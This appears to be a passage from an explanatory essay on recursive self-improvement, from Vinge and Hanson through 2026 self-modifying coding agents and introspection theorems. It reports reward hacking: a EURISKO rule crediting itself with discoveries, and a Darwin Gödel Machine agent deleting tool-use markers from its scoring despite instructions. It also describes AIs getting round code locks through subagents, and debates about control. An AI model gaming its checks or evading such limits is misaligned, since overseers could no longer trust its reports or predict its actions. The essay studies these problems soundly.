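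A network that "wakes up" in this sense need not be conscious. In the same issue of the magazine, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi explained a theory that consciousness depends on integrated information, roughly the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. A camera sensor with a million light detectors can record vast numbers of pictures, but it integrates nothing because each detector works independently. The cerebellum is a powerful computer, but its modules hardly interact, and people with damage to it remain fully conscious. A few billion brains exchanging messages seem more like the cerebellum than like a single brain, because each processes far more information than it exchanges with the others. Many researchers dispute the theory, but if it is right, the Internet could surpass every human at every task while only the people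 using it were conscious.

### Hanson's economy of copied brains

Hanson's alternative starts from economic history. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided the human past into eras, each with its own steady growth rate.

| Era | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | Population | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | Population, then output | About 900 years |
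| Industry | World output | About 15 years |

Each change of era took less time than the previous era had needed to double once. Farmers multiplied some 250 times as fast as hunters had, and the industrial economy grew about 60 times as fast as the farming one. Hanson expected another similar change to cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. His own ratios give longer times, since dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks and dividing it by 60 gives three months. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) gives a looser version of the pattern, in which each age grows over a hundred times faster than the last.

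Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the older figures are rough. Hanson also suggested two earlier eras, the growth of brains and the growth of the universe, but called them very speculative. He thought it would be foolish either to ignore the pattern or to be confident that it will continue.

To find what might cause another jump, he looked for something scarce throughout the economy. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a few per cent of a rich country's activity, so even a spectacular invention in one of them would not change the growth rate much. Human time and attention are scarce everywhere, and about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. A machine that could replace human labour would therefore affect growth far more than an invention in any one of those sectors.

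Hanson guessed that the best chance of getting such a machine within a century was to "put aside the attempt to understand the mind" and copy the brain. Technicians would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, combine the scan with models of how each type of part turns input signals into output signals, and run the result on a computer. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, this whole brain emulation would respond as the original person would. Its makers would need to understand neurons, but not how neurons together produce a mind. Even neurons may be harder to understand than he supposed. The neurobiologist Steven Rose, quoted in the same issue of the magazine, suspected that the brain also computes through genetic and hormonal processes, which a model of its wiring would miss.

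The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, but Hanson expected the first copy to cost millions and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. He gave several reasons why growth would then speed up. Employers could make trained workers as fast as needed, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. The price of computing had long fallen faster than the economy grew, so the price of workers would then fall just as fast. Computers would also improve faster as more of them were used.

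A textbook model of production shows why copying workers makes such a difference. Let *Y* be output, *K* the stock of machines and buildings, *L* the amount of labour and *A* the level of technology. If wages make up two-thirds of income, a common approximation is

$$Y = A K^{1/3} L^{2/3}.$$

Doubling machines and buildings alone multiplies output by the cube root of 2, an increase of about 26%. Doubling labour as well doubles output. Today's economy keeps being limited to the smaller gain because it can build factories much faster than it can raise engineers. An economy that can manufacture engineers can expand labour along with capital and get the full doubling.

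In this argument, growth comes from the work emulations do, so an emulation need not be cleverer than the person it was copied from. Hanson stressed that his forecast did not depend on how fast machine intelligence increases. He did expect emulations to be conscious and to have wills of their own, so his route would satisfy the demand for self-awareness, but only because the people copied were already aware.

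His guess about the method now looks wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the machines that do a growing share of skilled work are trained neural networks. But these networks have the properties his economic argument relies on. Once a company has trained a network, it can copy it cheaply and run the copies as fast as the hardware allows, and nobody has to understand in detail how they think.

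### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used copies in this way on one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how they did it.

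OpenAI's staff first gave groups of agents all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few easier ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they asked some groups to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had unexpectedly solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

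Agents could send messages only within their own group, so the staff used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that succeeded received such insights. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

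If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents did not rewrite themselves. They improved partway through because OpenAI switched them to a further trained version of the model.

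This is the best example so far of a large group of machines doing something that generations of mathematicians could not. How much the size of the group contributed is hard to tell, because the model was also significantly more capable than the best one OpenAI had released, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a smaller group given the same total computing time. People chose the problem and decided when to concentrate on it. The proof also draws heavily on work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to make a fluid blow up by stacking infinitely many smooth solutions, but only with a badly behaved outside force. If we count everyone whose ideas went into the proof, the result fits Vinge's Internet Scenario at least as well as it fits an account of AI working alone.

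Credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, has suggested that OpenAI benefited from work they did using its models. OpenAI denies having seen that work but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their usage helped improve its models.

### When a group is one intelligence

A group doesn't count as a superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense just because it can do things that none of its members can do alone. By that standard, an aircraft manufacturer would count, and so would the builders of the pyramids. In 2005 Vinge called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", but he still put the Singularity in the future.

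His definition requires creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Groups do best at work that people can divide. Ten thousand engineers can design an airliner because one team can work on the wing while another works on the brakes. On a task that can't be divided, such as writing a sonnet, a group does only as well as its best member. So whether a group surpasses humans in every dimension depends on how much intellectual work can be divided, and the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that mathematical research is easier to divide than most mathematicians would have guessed.

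Vinge also suggested that, in a world of strongly superhuman minds, the bandwidth of a connection might distinguish self from others. He thought such minds would exchange information at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. By this test, a committee is several minds because its members can share only the small part of their thinking they put into words, while the two halves of a brain count as one mind because a thick bundle of nerve fibres joins them.

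People would find it hard to raise their own bandwidth very far. Vinge thought that a direct link into the brain carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to work through menus. Connecting to the optic nerve might give a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision, and the link would take over a channel the person already used to see. He suggested growing the connections in animal embryos while the brain was still forming, but didn't expect this to succeed for years.

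Machines have fewer obstacles, but the Navier–Stokes agents were still closer to a very large committee than to a single mind. They sent 2.7 million messages while producing about 130 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model writes. That is about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, for every message. A group of *n* members contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs, or about 50 million for 10,000 agents. If each message went from one agent to one other, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged any. The agents did have one advantage over a human committee. Since they ran on the same model, each began with everything the others had learned in training, and they had to communicate only what they had found out since.

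That advantage bears on how small a group can be and still keep developing technology indefinitely, a question Anders Sandberg raised in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised. Sandberg guessed that the minimum lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. As knowledge grows, each project needs more kinds of specialist, so a small group can't get far ahead of everyone else in every field. A million copies of one person would not be enough at first, because they would all be experts in the same thing. A model trained on the literature of every field starts with much of the necessary variety.

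### A runaway or only faster growth

Sped-up emulations would be superhuman only in Vinge's weak sense, and several people in the 1998 discussion doubted that speed would achieve much more. Alexander Chislenko said that running a simulated insect a million times faster would only produce a very fast insect, a point similar to Vinge's about a sped-up dog. Max More argued that a sped-up human mind would still have a limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which millions of such minds working together would bring impressively fast improvements but no sharp break with the past.

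In his reply to Hanson in that discussion, Vinge allowed that a group could do better than this. He imagined a creature whose top level, which makes the decisions, is not much deeper than a human mind but coordinates an internal society far more complicated than ours. The whole would be more creative and competent than any person. If an organisation of emulations became that closely connected, it might reach strong superhumanity even though every member remained a human mind.

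Hanson rejected the standard itself because he thought human thought is general enough for people to understand a wide variety of possible minds, including much more capable ones. Individuals can handle only so much complexity, but he saw no such limit for humanity as a whole, since groups already manage systems that no member understands. He therefore expected the future to hold the usual uncertainty, not to be unknowable. Consistent with this, his 2008 article uses ordinary economics to forecast life after the transition in some detail. He predicted that wages per emulation would fall to the cost of running one, that the owners of property and machines would become enormously rich, and that investors would copy a few very productive people trillions of times.

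So Hanson and Vinge mean different things by a singularity. In Hanson's scheme, output in each era follows

$$Y(t) = Y_0 \, 2^{t/T},$$

where *T* is the doubling time. A new era brings a much smaller *T*, which then settles down. If *T* fell to one month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which would overwhelm any institution that works at human speed. But the growth would be steady, and an economist could go on forecasting it. Vinge expected each advance to arrive on a shorter time scale than the last, so that *T* itself would keep falling, and he expected the results to become unintelligible to people.

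If employers in Hanson's economy train a few emulations intensively and copy only the best, the average worker improves, but only up to the level of the best human anyone has scanned. To go further, somebody has to change the design. An economy with millions of fast researchers could assign many of them to that work, and in 1998 Hanson expected some quick growth from the easiest modifications to copied minds. The cautious way to test a change is to make it to a fresh copy of an emulated brain, compare the copy with the original, and keep whichever works better, so the researchers would not need to experiment on themselves.

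## Whether self-modification differs from designing another system

If an emulated researcher alters a copy of her own brain, prefers the result and switches the original off, one observer might say that she modified herself and another might describe the same events as building a successor. The distinction matters only if something else depends on it, such as how capable the new system can become or how well people can understand it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped found.

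### Yudkowsky and Christiano on AI that never rewrites itself

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that does not rewrite itself to any great extent. It gets its power from other sources, such as a very large computer cluster. The example is a system something like deep learning that runs on Google's or Amazon's machines and can work out how proteins fold and how to build nanotechnology, while its makers continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve. Yudkowsky thought such a system would be much easier to keep safe because its makers would know its algorithms before they switched it on, and it would still be using them a month later. Problems such as making sure an AI keeps its goals when it rewrites itself would become far simpler.

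Makers who rule out self-improvement give up whatever ability it would have added, and nobody knows how much that is. If it is a lot, a careful project will fall behind a reckless one. Yudkowsky gave this as one reason MIRI did not limit its research to designs that don't improve themselves.

The leading models of 2026 fit about half the description. They run on vast clusters and do not rewrite themselves, but their makers understand the training algorithm much better than they understand the networks it produces.

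Christiano saw "no meaningful distinction" between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. People already do AI research with powerful software tools, and he expected the tools to improve until human involvement no longer helped. Whether better tools leave people with more or less understanding of the systems they build depends on the tools, not on whether a tool is working on itself. He also argued that if people can control one year's AI systems, letting those systems help design the next year's adds no significant difficulty. If an AI starts designing other AIs against its makers' wishes, they must have lost control of it before then.

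Christiano could think of one case in which the distinction would matter. If a project developed AI slowly and had somehow stopped all its outside competitors, its own AI might create an internal rival, which might grow powerful enough to overwhelm it. That would require extremely fast improvement, but he expected improvement to be fairly smooth.

Yudkowsky replied that this was the kind of scenario that worried him. He thought it extremely likely that AI systems would be able to invent AI algorithms but be no help in keeping the results under control. Christiano agreed that AI might help less with control than with inventing algorithms, since engineers can measure whether a program performs better but may need a person to judge whether it is under control. He did not think this showed that AI would be no help. He also granted that keeping the same designs for longer makes control somewhat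 easier, but he regarded that as an ordinary trade of performance for safety.

In his reply, Yudkowsky worried about AI inventing algorithms that existing methods of inspection would not work on, which is a different concern from the one "non-self-improving" suggests. He said that people could describe a neural network in training as improving itself, but that training does not change the algorithm so much that they no longer understand it. A separate successor built from algorithms that resist inspection should therefore worry him as much as a self-rewrite would, while an AI that retrained itself by a familiar method should worry him less. The two men disagreed about how much it matters if an AI, rather than a person, invented the algorithm. They may not have disagreed much about whether it matters if an AI changes itself or builds another system.

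The Löbian obstacle can affect even an agent that neither rewrites itself nor builds a successor, because the agent must still rely on its own future decisions. According to Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an agent that cannot formally trust its own reasoning has no reason even to value its own continued existence.

### What a ban on self-modification would prevent

Developers who intend to build an AI that does not modify itself may not get one. Arbital gives the example of the calculator. People cannot edit the parts of their brains that do arithmetic, which are slow and make mistakes, so they built calculators and now think about arithmetic differently. An AI might do something similar whenever the way it thinks differs from the way it would prefer to think.

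Suppose an AI has a poor built-in method for searching through possible plans, and its makers have locked its code. It writes a small planning program, saves it in an ordinary folder and uses it on every problem. The locked code is unchanged, but anyone who studied that code to predict the AI's plans will now predict them badly. According to Arbital, an AI of this kind might need constant supervision, and supervisors might still miss some cases.

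Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an argument much like Omohundro's in his July 2015 LessWrong post *Self-improvement without self-modification*. An AI that can't change its own code can improve a subagent, a separate program that works for it. If it can change only some of its code, that may be enough. For example, a planner that can't change its planning code but can edit its memory can fill that memory with better plans.

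How much an AI loses by building instead of rewriting depends on what its hardware lets it do. Any AI that can write and run programs can, in principle, run a better AI. It may just run it slowly. For a program *P*, the penalty is

$$\text{penalty}(P) = \frac{\text{time the AI takes to run } P \text{ by whatever means it has}}{\text{time } P \text{ takes when it runs directly on the same machine}}.$$

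If the AI can write and run machine code, the penalty is 1, and a lock on its own code slows it by almost nothing. If it can only use a slow programming language, the penalty might be ten or a hundred. For a person working through *P* with pencil and paper, the penalty would be in the billions, which is why nobody becomes superintelligent this way.

A ban on self-modification would stop a system from changing between testing and use, so the test results would still apply to the part tested. It would also prevent accidents in which an agent breaks itself. But it would not stop an agent from writing a better agent, and two agents could improve each other without either touching its own code. To close off these routes, the ban would have to cover writing programs, running them, and getting other machines or people to do so. An AI under this broader ban could not work as a programmer, which is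 one of the main things people want AI for.

### EURISKO

The best-known early program that rewrote itself was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford and used most successfully in the early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and stored them in the same format as everything else it reasoned about, so a rule for improving ideas could also apply to other rules or to itself. Each rule had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a success.

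In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of the space combat game Traveller, and won. He won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the rules. But he had sifted the program's ideas by hand between runs, and he credited himself with about 60% of the victory.

Lenat later described a new rule that reached almost the highest possible worth, although nobody could see its use. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to fix because EURISKO's rules could change all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the program where the rules could not change it. Another rule was that all machine-made rules were bad and should be deleted. Luckily, this rule was itself machine-made and was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

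In the Arbital exchange, Yudkowsky cited EURISKO as a program that achieved some self-improvement, though Lenat had to deal with every problem of control himself. EURISKO's successors used automatic tests in place of Lenat's manual sifting.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the Gödel machine's demand for proof and let a program keep changes that worked in practice. Their agent is a Python program around a language model whose weights never change. It starts with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each round goes as follows:

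1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model reads the records of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, starting with ten and going on to more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

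The archive keeps the search from getting stuck, because a change that hurts at first may make a better one possible later. If agent *i* solves a fraction *α*ᵢ of its tasks and has *n*ᵢ working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and already has nine children therefore has about the same chance as one that solves a fifth and has none.

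After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best attempt. These changes are useful, but a human programmer would probably have thought of them. Some carried over well to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, though, the evolved agent beat the starting one by little more than a percentage point with each of two other models.

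Zhang and colleagues also measured what self-improvement contributed. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, however good its descendants became. Write *g*₀ for the original agent, *p* for the chosen parent and *c* for the child. The two procedures differ in one place:

$$c = p.\mathrm{modify}(p) \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad c = g_0.\mathrm{modify}(p).$$

With the improver fixed in this way, the best agent reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. So 19 of the 30 points gained were possible without improving the improver, which apparently accounted for the other 11. On the Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent reached 28.0% with the fixed improver and 38.0% with the improving one. About 51% of the child agents produced by the improving version could still edit code, compared with 33% of those produced by the fixed one.

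The comparison is imperfect because the self-improving SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the run with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. With the same budget, the fixed improver could have made about twice as many attempts, but its progress had largely stopped, so the extra attempts might not have helped much. The difference on Polyglot is also small, at five tasks out of fifty.

In both runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the parent stays in the archive unchanged and the child is a separate program. The machine builds successors from edited copies, so it doesn't modify itself if self-modification means that a system continues as the changed system. Its advantage came from letting improved agents do the next round of improving, as Good's machines were supposed to do. A laboratory could get the same benefit by having its best agent write a new one from scratch.

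Other programs do change while they run. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), *Gödel Agent* replaces parts of its own code in the computer's memory, and *Live-SWE-Agent* rewrites its tools while repairing software. The survey also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which stays closer to the archive method but evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform.

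### Agents that rewrite their own method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an overlap between its tasks and self-modification. Both involve programming, so an agent that gets better at one will probably get better at the other. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at rewriting its own code. The agents also cannot change the step that decides what to improve, which humans wrote.

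In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program that can edit both. They tested it on predicting whether AI conferences had accepted particular papers and on writing the reward signals that train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the results beside those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| System and task | Starting agent | Best agent, improver fixed | Best agent, improver can change |
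|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot (50 tasks) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| Hyperagents, paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 |

The paper review result supports self-modification less strongly than it appears to. The starting agent scored zero only because it did not give its answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from learning to do so. In a typical run, the fixed improver did not manage even that in a hundred rounds, so it must have been very weak, and the comparison shows that a weak improver stays weak if nobody changes it.

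The researchers also adapted the original Darwin Gödel Machine to the two tasks by hand, and it scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. The hyperagents scored somewhat higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. Self-modification therefore saved the researchers some engineering and may have done slightly better than their manual changes.

In a more informative experiment, they took improvers from finished runs, froze them, and had them produce agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the frozen improvers raised the score from 0.0 to 0.630. Transferring only the improver to the new task gave almost the same result, 0.620, while transferring only the part that did the old tasks gave 0.100. The original improver typically made no progress. The gain therefore came from a skill in improving other programs, and that skill still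 worked after the researchers had stopped it from changing. When they let the transferred agents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the score reached 0.640.

Self-modification produced these good improvers, but it was hardly needed once they existed. The same code would have worked just as well if a team of engineers had written it.

Some of what the improvers had learned was surprisingly ordinary, such as keeping tables of scores and writing notes to read in later rounds. In one note, an improver recorded that the 66th version of the paper reviewer had accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had dropped to 52%. The improver attributed the problem to an overcorrection in the previous version and proposed stricter grounds for rejection.

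Zhang and colleagues do not think their results establish self-accelerating improvement. On the grading task, agents with experience from earlier runs reached 0.640 after 200 rounds and agents without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. In these experiments, starting with a better improver sped up progress but did not clearly improve the final result.

### Improvement without test scores

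All of these systems need to try each new agent on a set of tasks, which is slow and may reward tricks that work only on those tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed that step. In each round, their system, ELITE, examines its own code for weaknesses and proposes seven improvements. It builds a separate version of itself for each improvement, and fixed scripts discard any version that does not run properly. The model then reads the code of the remaining versions, works out which changes fit together, and writes one new agent that combines them. If this agent passes a stricter set of scripts, it replaces its parent. The scripts check, for instance, that the program starts and can call its tools, but not whether it can solve a task.

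ELITE raised a starting agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised the same agent's score to 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 88.3%, but each needed about 800 trial runs on tasks, while ELITE needed none. ELITE took about five hours and $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

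ELITE's agents also improved on benchmarks not used in the search. They scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot, up from 64.0% on each. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ended slightly below their starting scores on both, which suggests that much of their progress was specific to the tasks used to select them. With a stronger model (Claude Opus 5.5) and a different starting agent, ELITE raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7% to 83.3%.

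The scripts were essential, because without them the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly worse than that of the agent ELITE had started from. But a version could pass them and still perform badly. Of the seven versions in the first successful round of one run, six later solved more than three-quarters of the tasks and one solved only 3.3%. The model must have judged versions mostly by reading their code, where other systems rely on test scores.

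### When self-revision levels off

In the same run, the first new agent ELITE accepted scored 81.7%, a gain of 21.7 points. The next four added only 5 points in total, and two of them lowered the score.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a simple reason to expect gains to shrink like this. Suppose that an agent can reach only a fixed set of changes, and that nothing it can reach has a quality above *B*. If it starts at quality *V*₀ and gains *η*ₜ on average in round *t*, the gains cannot add up to more than the room available:

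$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V_0.$$

The gains must therefore shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 0.6 with a ceiling of 1 can gain 0.05 at most eight times.

A self-modifying system can avoid a plateau only if the set of changes it can make keeps growing. Suppose an agent writes and keeps a script that lets it test one part of a program in isolation. It can now check repairs that it could not check before, although its weights are the same. But the system may still reach a plateau, because each new tool may bring a smaller gain than the last, as each round did for Yudkowsky's imaginary compiler.

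Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that fixed weights eventually limit what a system can do, however good its scaffold becomes. They compare it to a craftsman, who can buy sharper tools but won't become more skilful by rearranging his workshop. They conclude that auditors of AI systems should look for changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. Companies' safety rules mostly call for a new assessment after further training, so an agent that only rewrote its own tools might not trigger one.

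The inequality is certainly true, and its algebra was checked by computer, but it is less clear how much it explains. When agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 software faults, the average gain per round with the stronger model fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But the easy faults were gone after the first round, which would produce the same pattern. In 401 real sessions of programming with AI, the amount of code that changed also tended to fall from one step to the next, but it fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. The paper describes an experiment that would help to settle the matter, in which the model stays fixed while the scaffold gains one ability at a time, but this experiment has not been run.

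Even if they are right, the ceiling could be far above human ability. Benchmarks cannot show how high it is, because a score capped at 100% has to level off. The inequality also does not distinguish an agent that edits itself from one that builds successors. A company that trains one model after another can get past a ceiling set by fixed weights, since every new model has new weights.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also show that choosing the best answer from several agents can reach the best agent's ceiling sooner but cannot raise it. A majority vote might do better if the agents failed on different problems. But the 30 agents they tested, all from one family of models, tended to fail on the same faults, and a majority failed on 23 of the 55.

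### What these systems cannot change

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can rewrite their tools and workflow, but not the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing parent agents. Hyperagents can also rewrite the part that makes improvements, but in the main experiments they could not change the tasks, the scoring or the choice of parents either. ELITE has no scores, but its agents cannot change the scripts that determine whether a new version may replace the old one. None of the three systems changes its model's weights.

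Keeping the test out of the system's reach makes experiments easier to compare and prevents the kind of cheating that Lenat found in EURISKO. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine was asked to stop its model from pretending to have used tools. The scoring program looked for markers that the agent's code recorded whenever the model really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which were in code it could edit, although it had been instructed to leave them alone.

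A fixed test also keeps human judgment in the process. People wrote the repairs and tests in SWE-bench, decided which conference papers to accept, and graded the Olympiad solutions. The systems reuse those judgments thousands of times. This works only for tasks where people have already decided what counts as success or where a machine can check the answer.

Researchers have therefore looked for other signals. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that let a system improve while people are using it. Some use the model's confidence in its answer, or check whether it gives the same answer to slightly different versions of a question. Others have the model reconstruct missing parts of its input, or train it on its own best guesses. Any of these can reinforce a mistake that the model makes confidently and consistently. Feedback from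 a tool or from the outside world is more reliable, provided the system cannot tamper with it.

Ren and colleagues found an example of the risk. In one variant of ELITE, a model compared the seven new versions in pairs and chose the one it judged best. The resulting agent scored 85.0% on SWE-bench Pro, almost as much as the full method, and its score on the checked version of SWE-bench rose from 64.0% to 72.0%. But its score on Polyglot dropped from 64.0% to 46.0%. This was a single run, so the drop may have been bad luck. If not, the model chose changes that helped the agent on both sets of SWE-bench tasks but hurt it on Polyglot's exercises.

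Some systems change their own weights during use. Niu and colleagues describe methods that adjust anything from a few parameters to the whole network, although much of this work aims to keep a model reliable when its inputs change, not to make it more intelligent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the script that trains its model. They left this out because training takes so much computing power. An agent that did so would edit the script, wait while a data centre trained a new network, and then hand its work over to that network, much as a laboratory does when it builds a successor.

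## Whether an improver needs a model of itself

An agent that rewrites the script that trains its model needs a copy of the script. It is less obvious that it needs to know anything else about itself, such as which problems it tends to get wrong or how a given change would affect it. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that it does, because a system can keep improving without human help only if it can simulate its own workings and use the results to change itself. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who built the Darwin Gödel Machine.) They call this ability introspection. It is a kind of computation, so their argument doesn't depend on whether the system has experiences. Theirs is the strongest current argument that some form of self-awareness is necessary, and it starts from an idea of John von Neumann's.

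### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s von Neumann noticed that machines seemed to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine that stamps out bolts, for example, is far more complicated than a bolt. But living things have offspring as complicated as they are and, over many generations, more complicated ones. He suspected that machines below a critical level of complication build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complicated as themselves, and the process can become "explosive". He never defined complication exactly, but he meant the ability to do difficult and involved things, not the number of parts.

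He then designed a machine that would be above the threshold. It floats in a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts. Write *d*(*X*) for a tape that describes a machine *X*. The design has four components:

- The constructor, *A*, reads any such tape and builds the machine it describes.
- The copier, *B*, duplicates a tape without interpreting it.
- The controller, *C*, runs the constructor and the copier in the right order.
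- The tape, *d*(*A* + *B* + *C*), describes the other three components.

To reproduce, the controller has the copier duplicate the tape. It then has the constructor read one copy and build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, it attaches the spare copy to the new machine and releases it. The result is a second complete system,

$$A + B + C + d(A + B + C).$$

The tape describes the machine but not itself. If the tape also had to describe itself, that description would need to contain another description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the tape in two ways, as instructions for the constructor and as an object for the copier to duplicate. Cells use DNA in the same two ways.

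This design can also evolve. Suppose the machine has an extra part, *D*, that does some other job, and the tape describes it too. A random error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. But an error in the description of *D* changes what the offspring can do, and later generations inherit the change, which is occasionally an improvement.

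### Programs that contain their own description

The same trick works in software. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a gap at `%r`. The last instruction fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. Like von Neumann's tape, the text is used both as a pattern to follow and as something to copy.

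In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that covers much more than printing. Write *φ*ₑ for the function that a program *e* computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. Let *f* be any mechanical procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of a program. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is some program *e* for which

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

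The theorem means that, for any procedure *f* that alters programs, at least one program *e* behaves exactly like its altered version. If *f* turns a text *x* into a program that prints *x*, then *e* prints its own text, so *e* is a quine. More generally, a programmer can write code as though it had access to its own complete source, because the theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

None of this requires a program to understand its code. The quine above contains a perfect description of itself but can only print it.

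### What the introspection theorems prove

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang choose an *f* that simulates programs. Their procedure *f*ₜ takes a program *x* and runs it on a simulated computer for at most *T* steps, so that the simulation always ends. By Kleene's theorem, some program *e*\* does this to itself:

$$\varphi_{e^*} \simeq \varphi_{f_T(e^*)}.$$

To turn simulation into improvement, Zhang and colleagues add an evaluator *V*, which judges the record of the simulation, and a modifier *M*, which uses the judgement to rewrite the code. Applying the theorem to the whole sequence gives a program *ω* with

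$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))}.$$

When *ω* runs, it reconstructs its own source, simulates it, evaluates the result and writes a new program, which then runs and does the same. Read literally, this means that the simulated copy starts by simulating another copy. A useful version would have to simulate only the part of the program that performs the task.

They prove that a program built this way can eventually turn itself into any other program, so it can eventually change any part of its code. In the proof, the program steps through all possible texts in order of length, with an evaluator that accepts everything, until it reaches the target program. For a target 1,000 bits long, that means roughly 10³⁰¹ texts. The theorem shows which programs the program could become, but gives no reason to think it will get better.

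Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem that bears more directly on whether a self-model is necessary. They assume a finite program that receives none of its own code from outside, works out its changes itself, and can write any text into any part of its code while leaving the rest as it was. They prove that such a program must store a description of itself, along with machinery for expanding the description into the full code.

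The proof considers an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the program must output its entire code without outside help, so it must generate that code from something it stores. It can't store a literal copy, because no finite text contains a complete copy of itself as a smaller part. So it must store a description and expand it, as a quine does.

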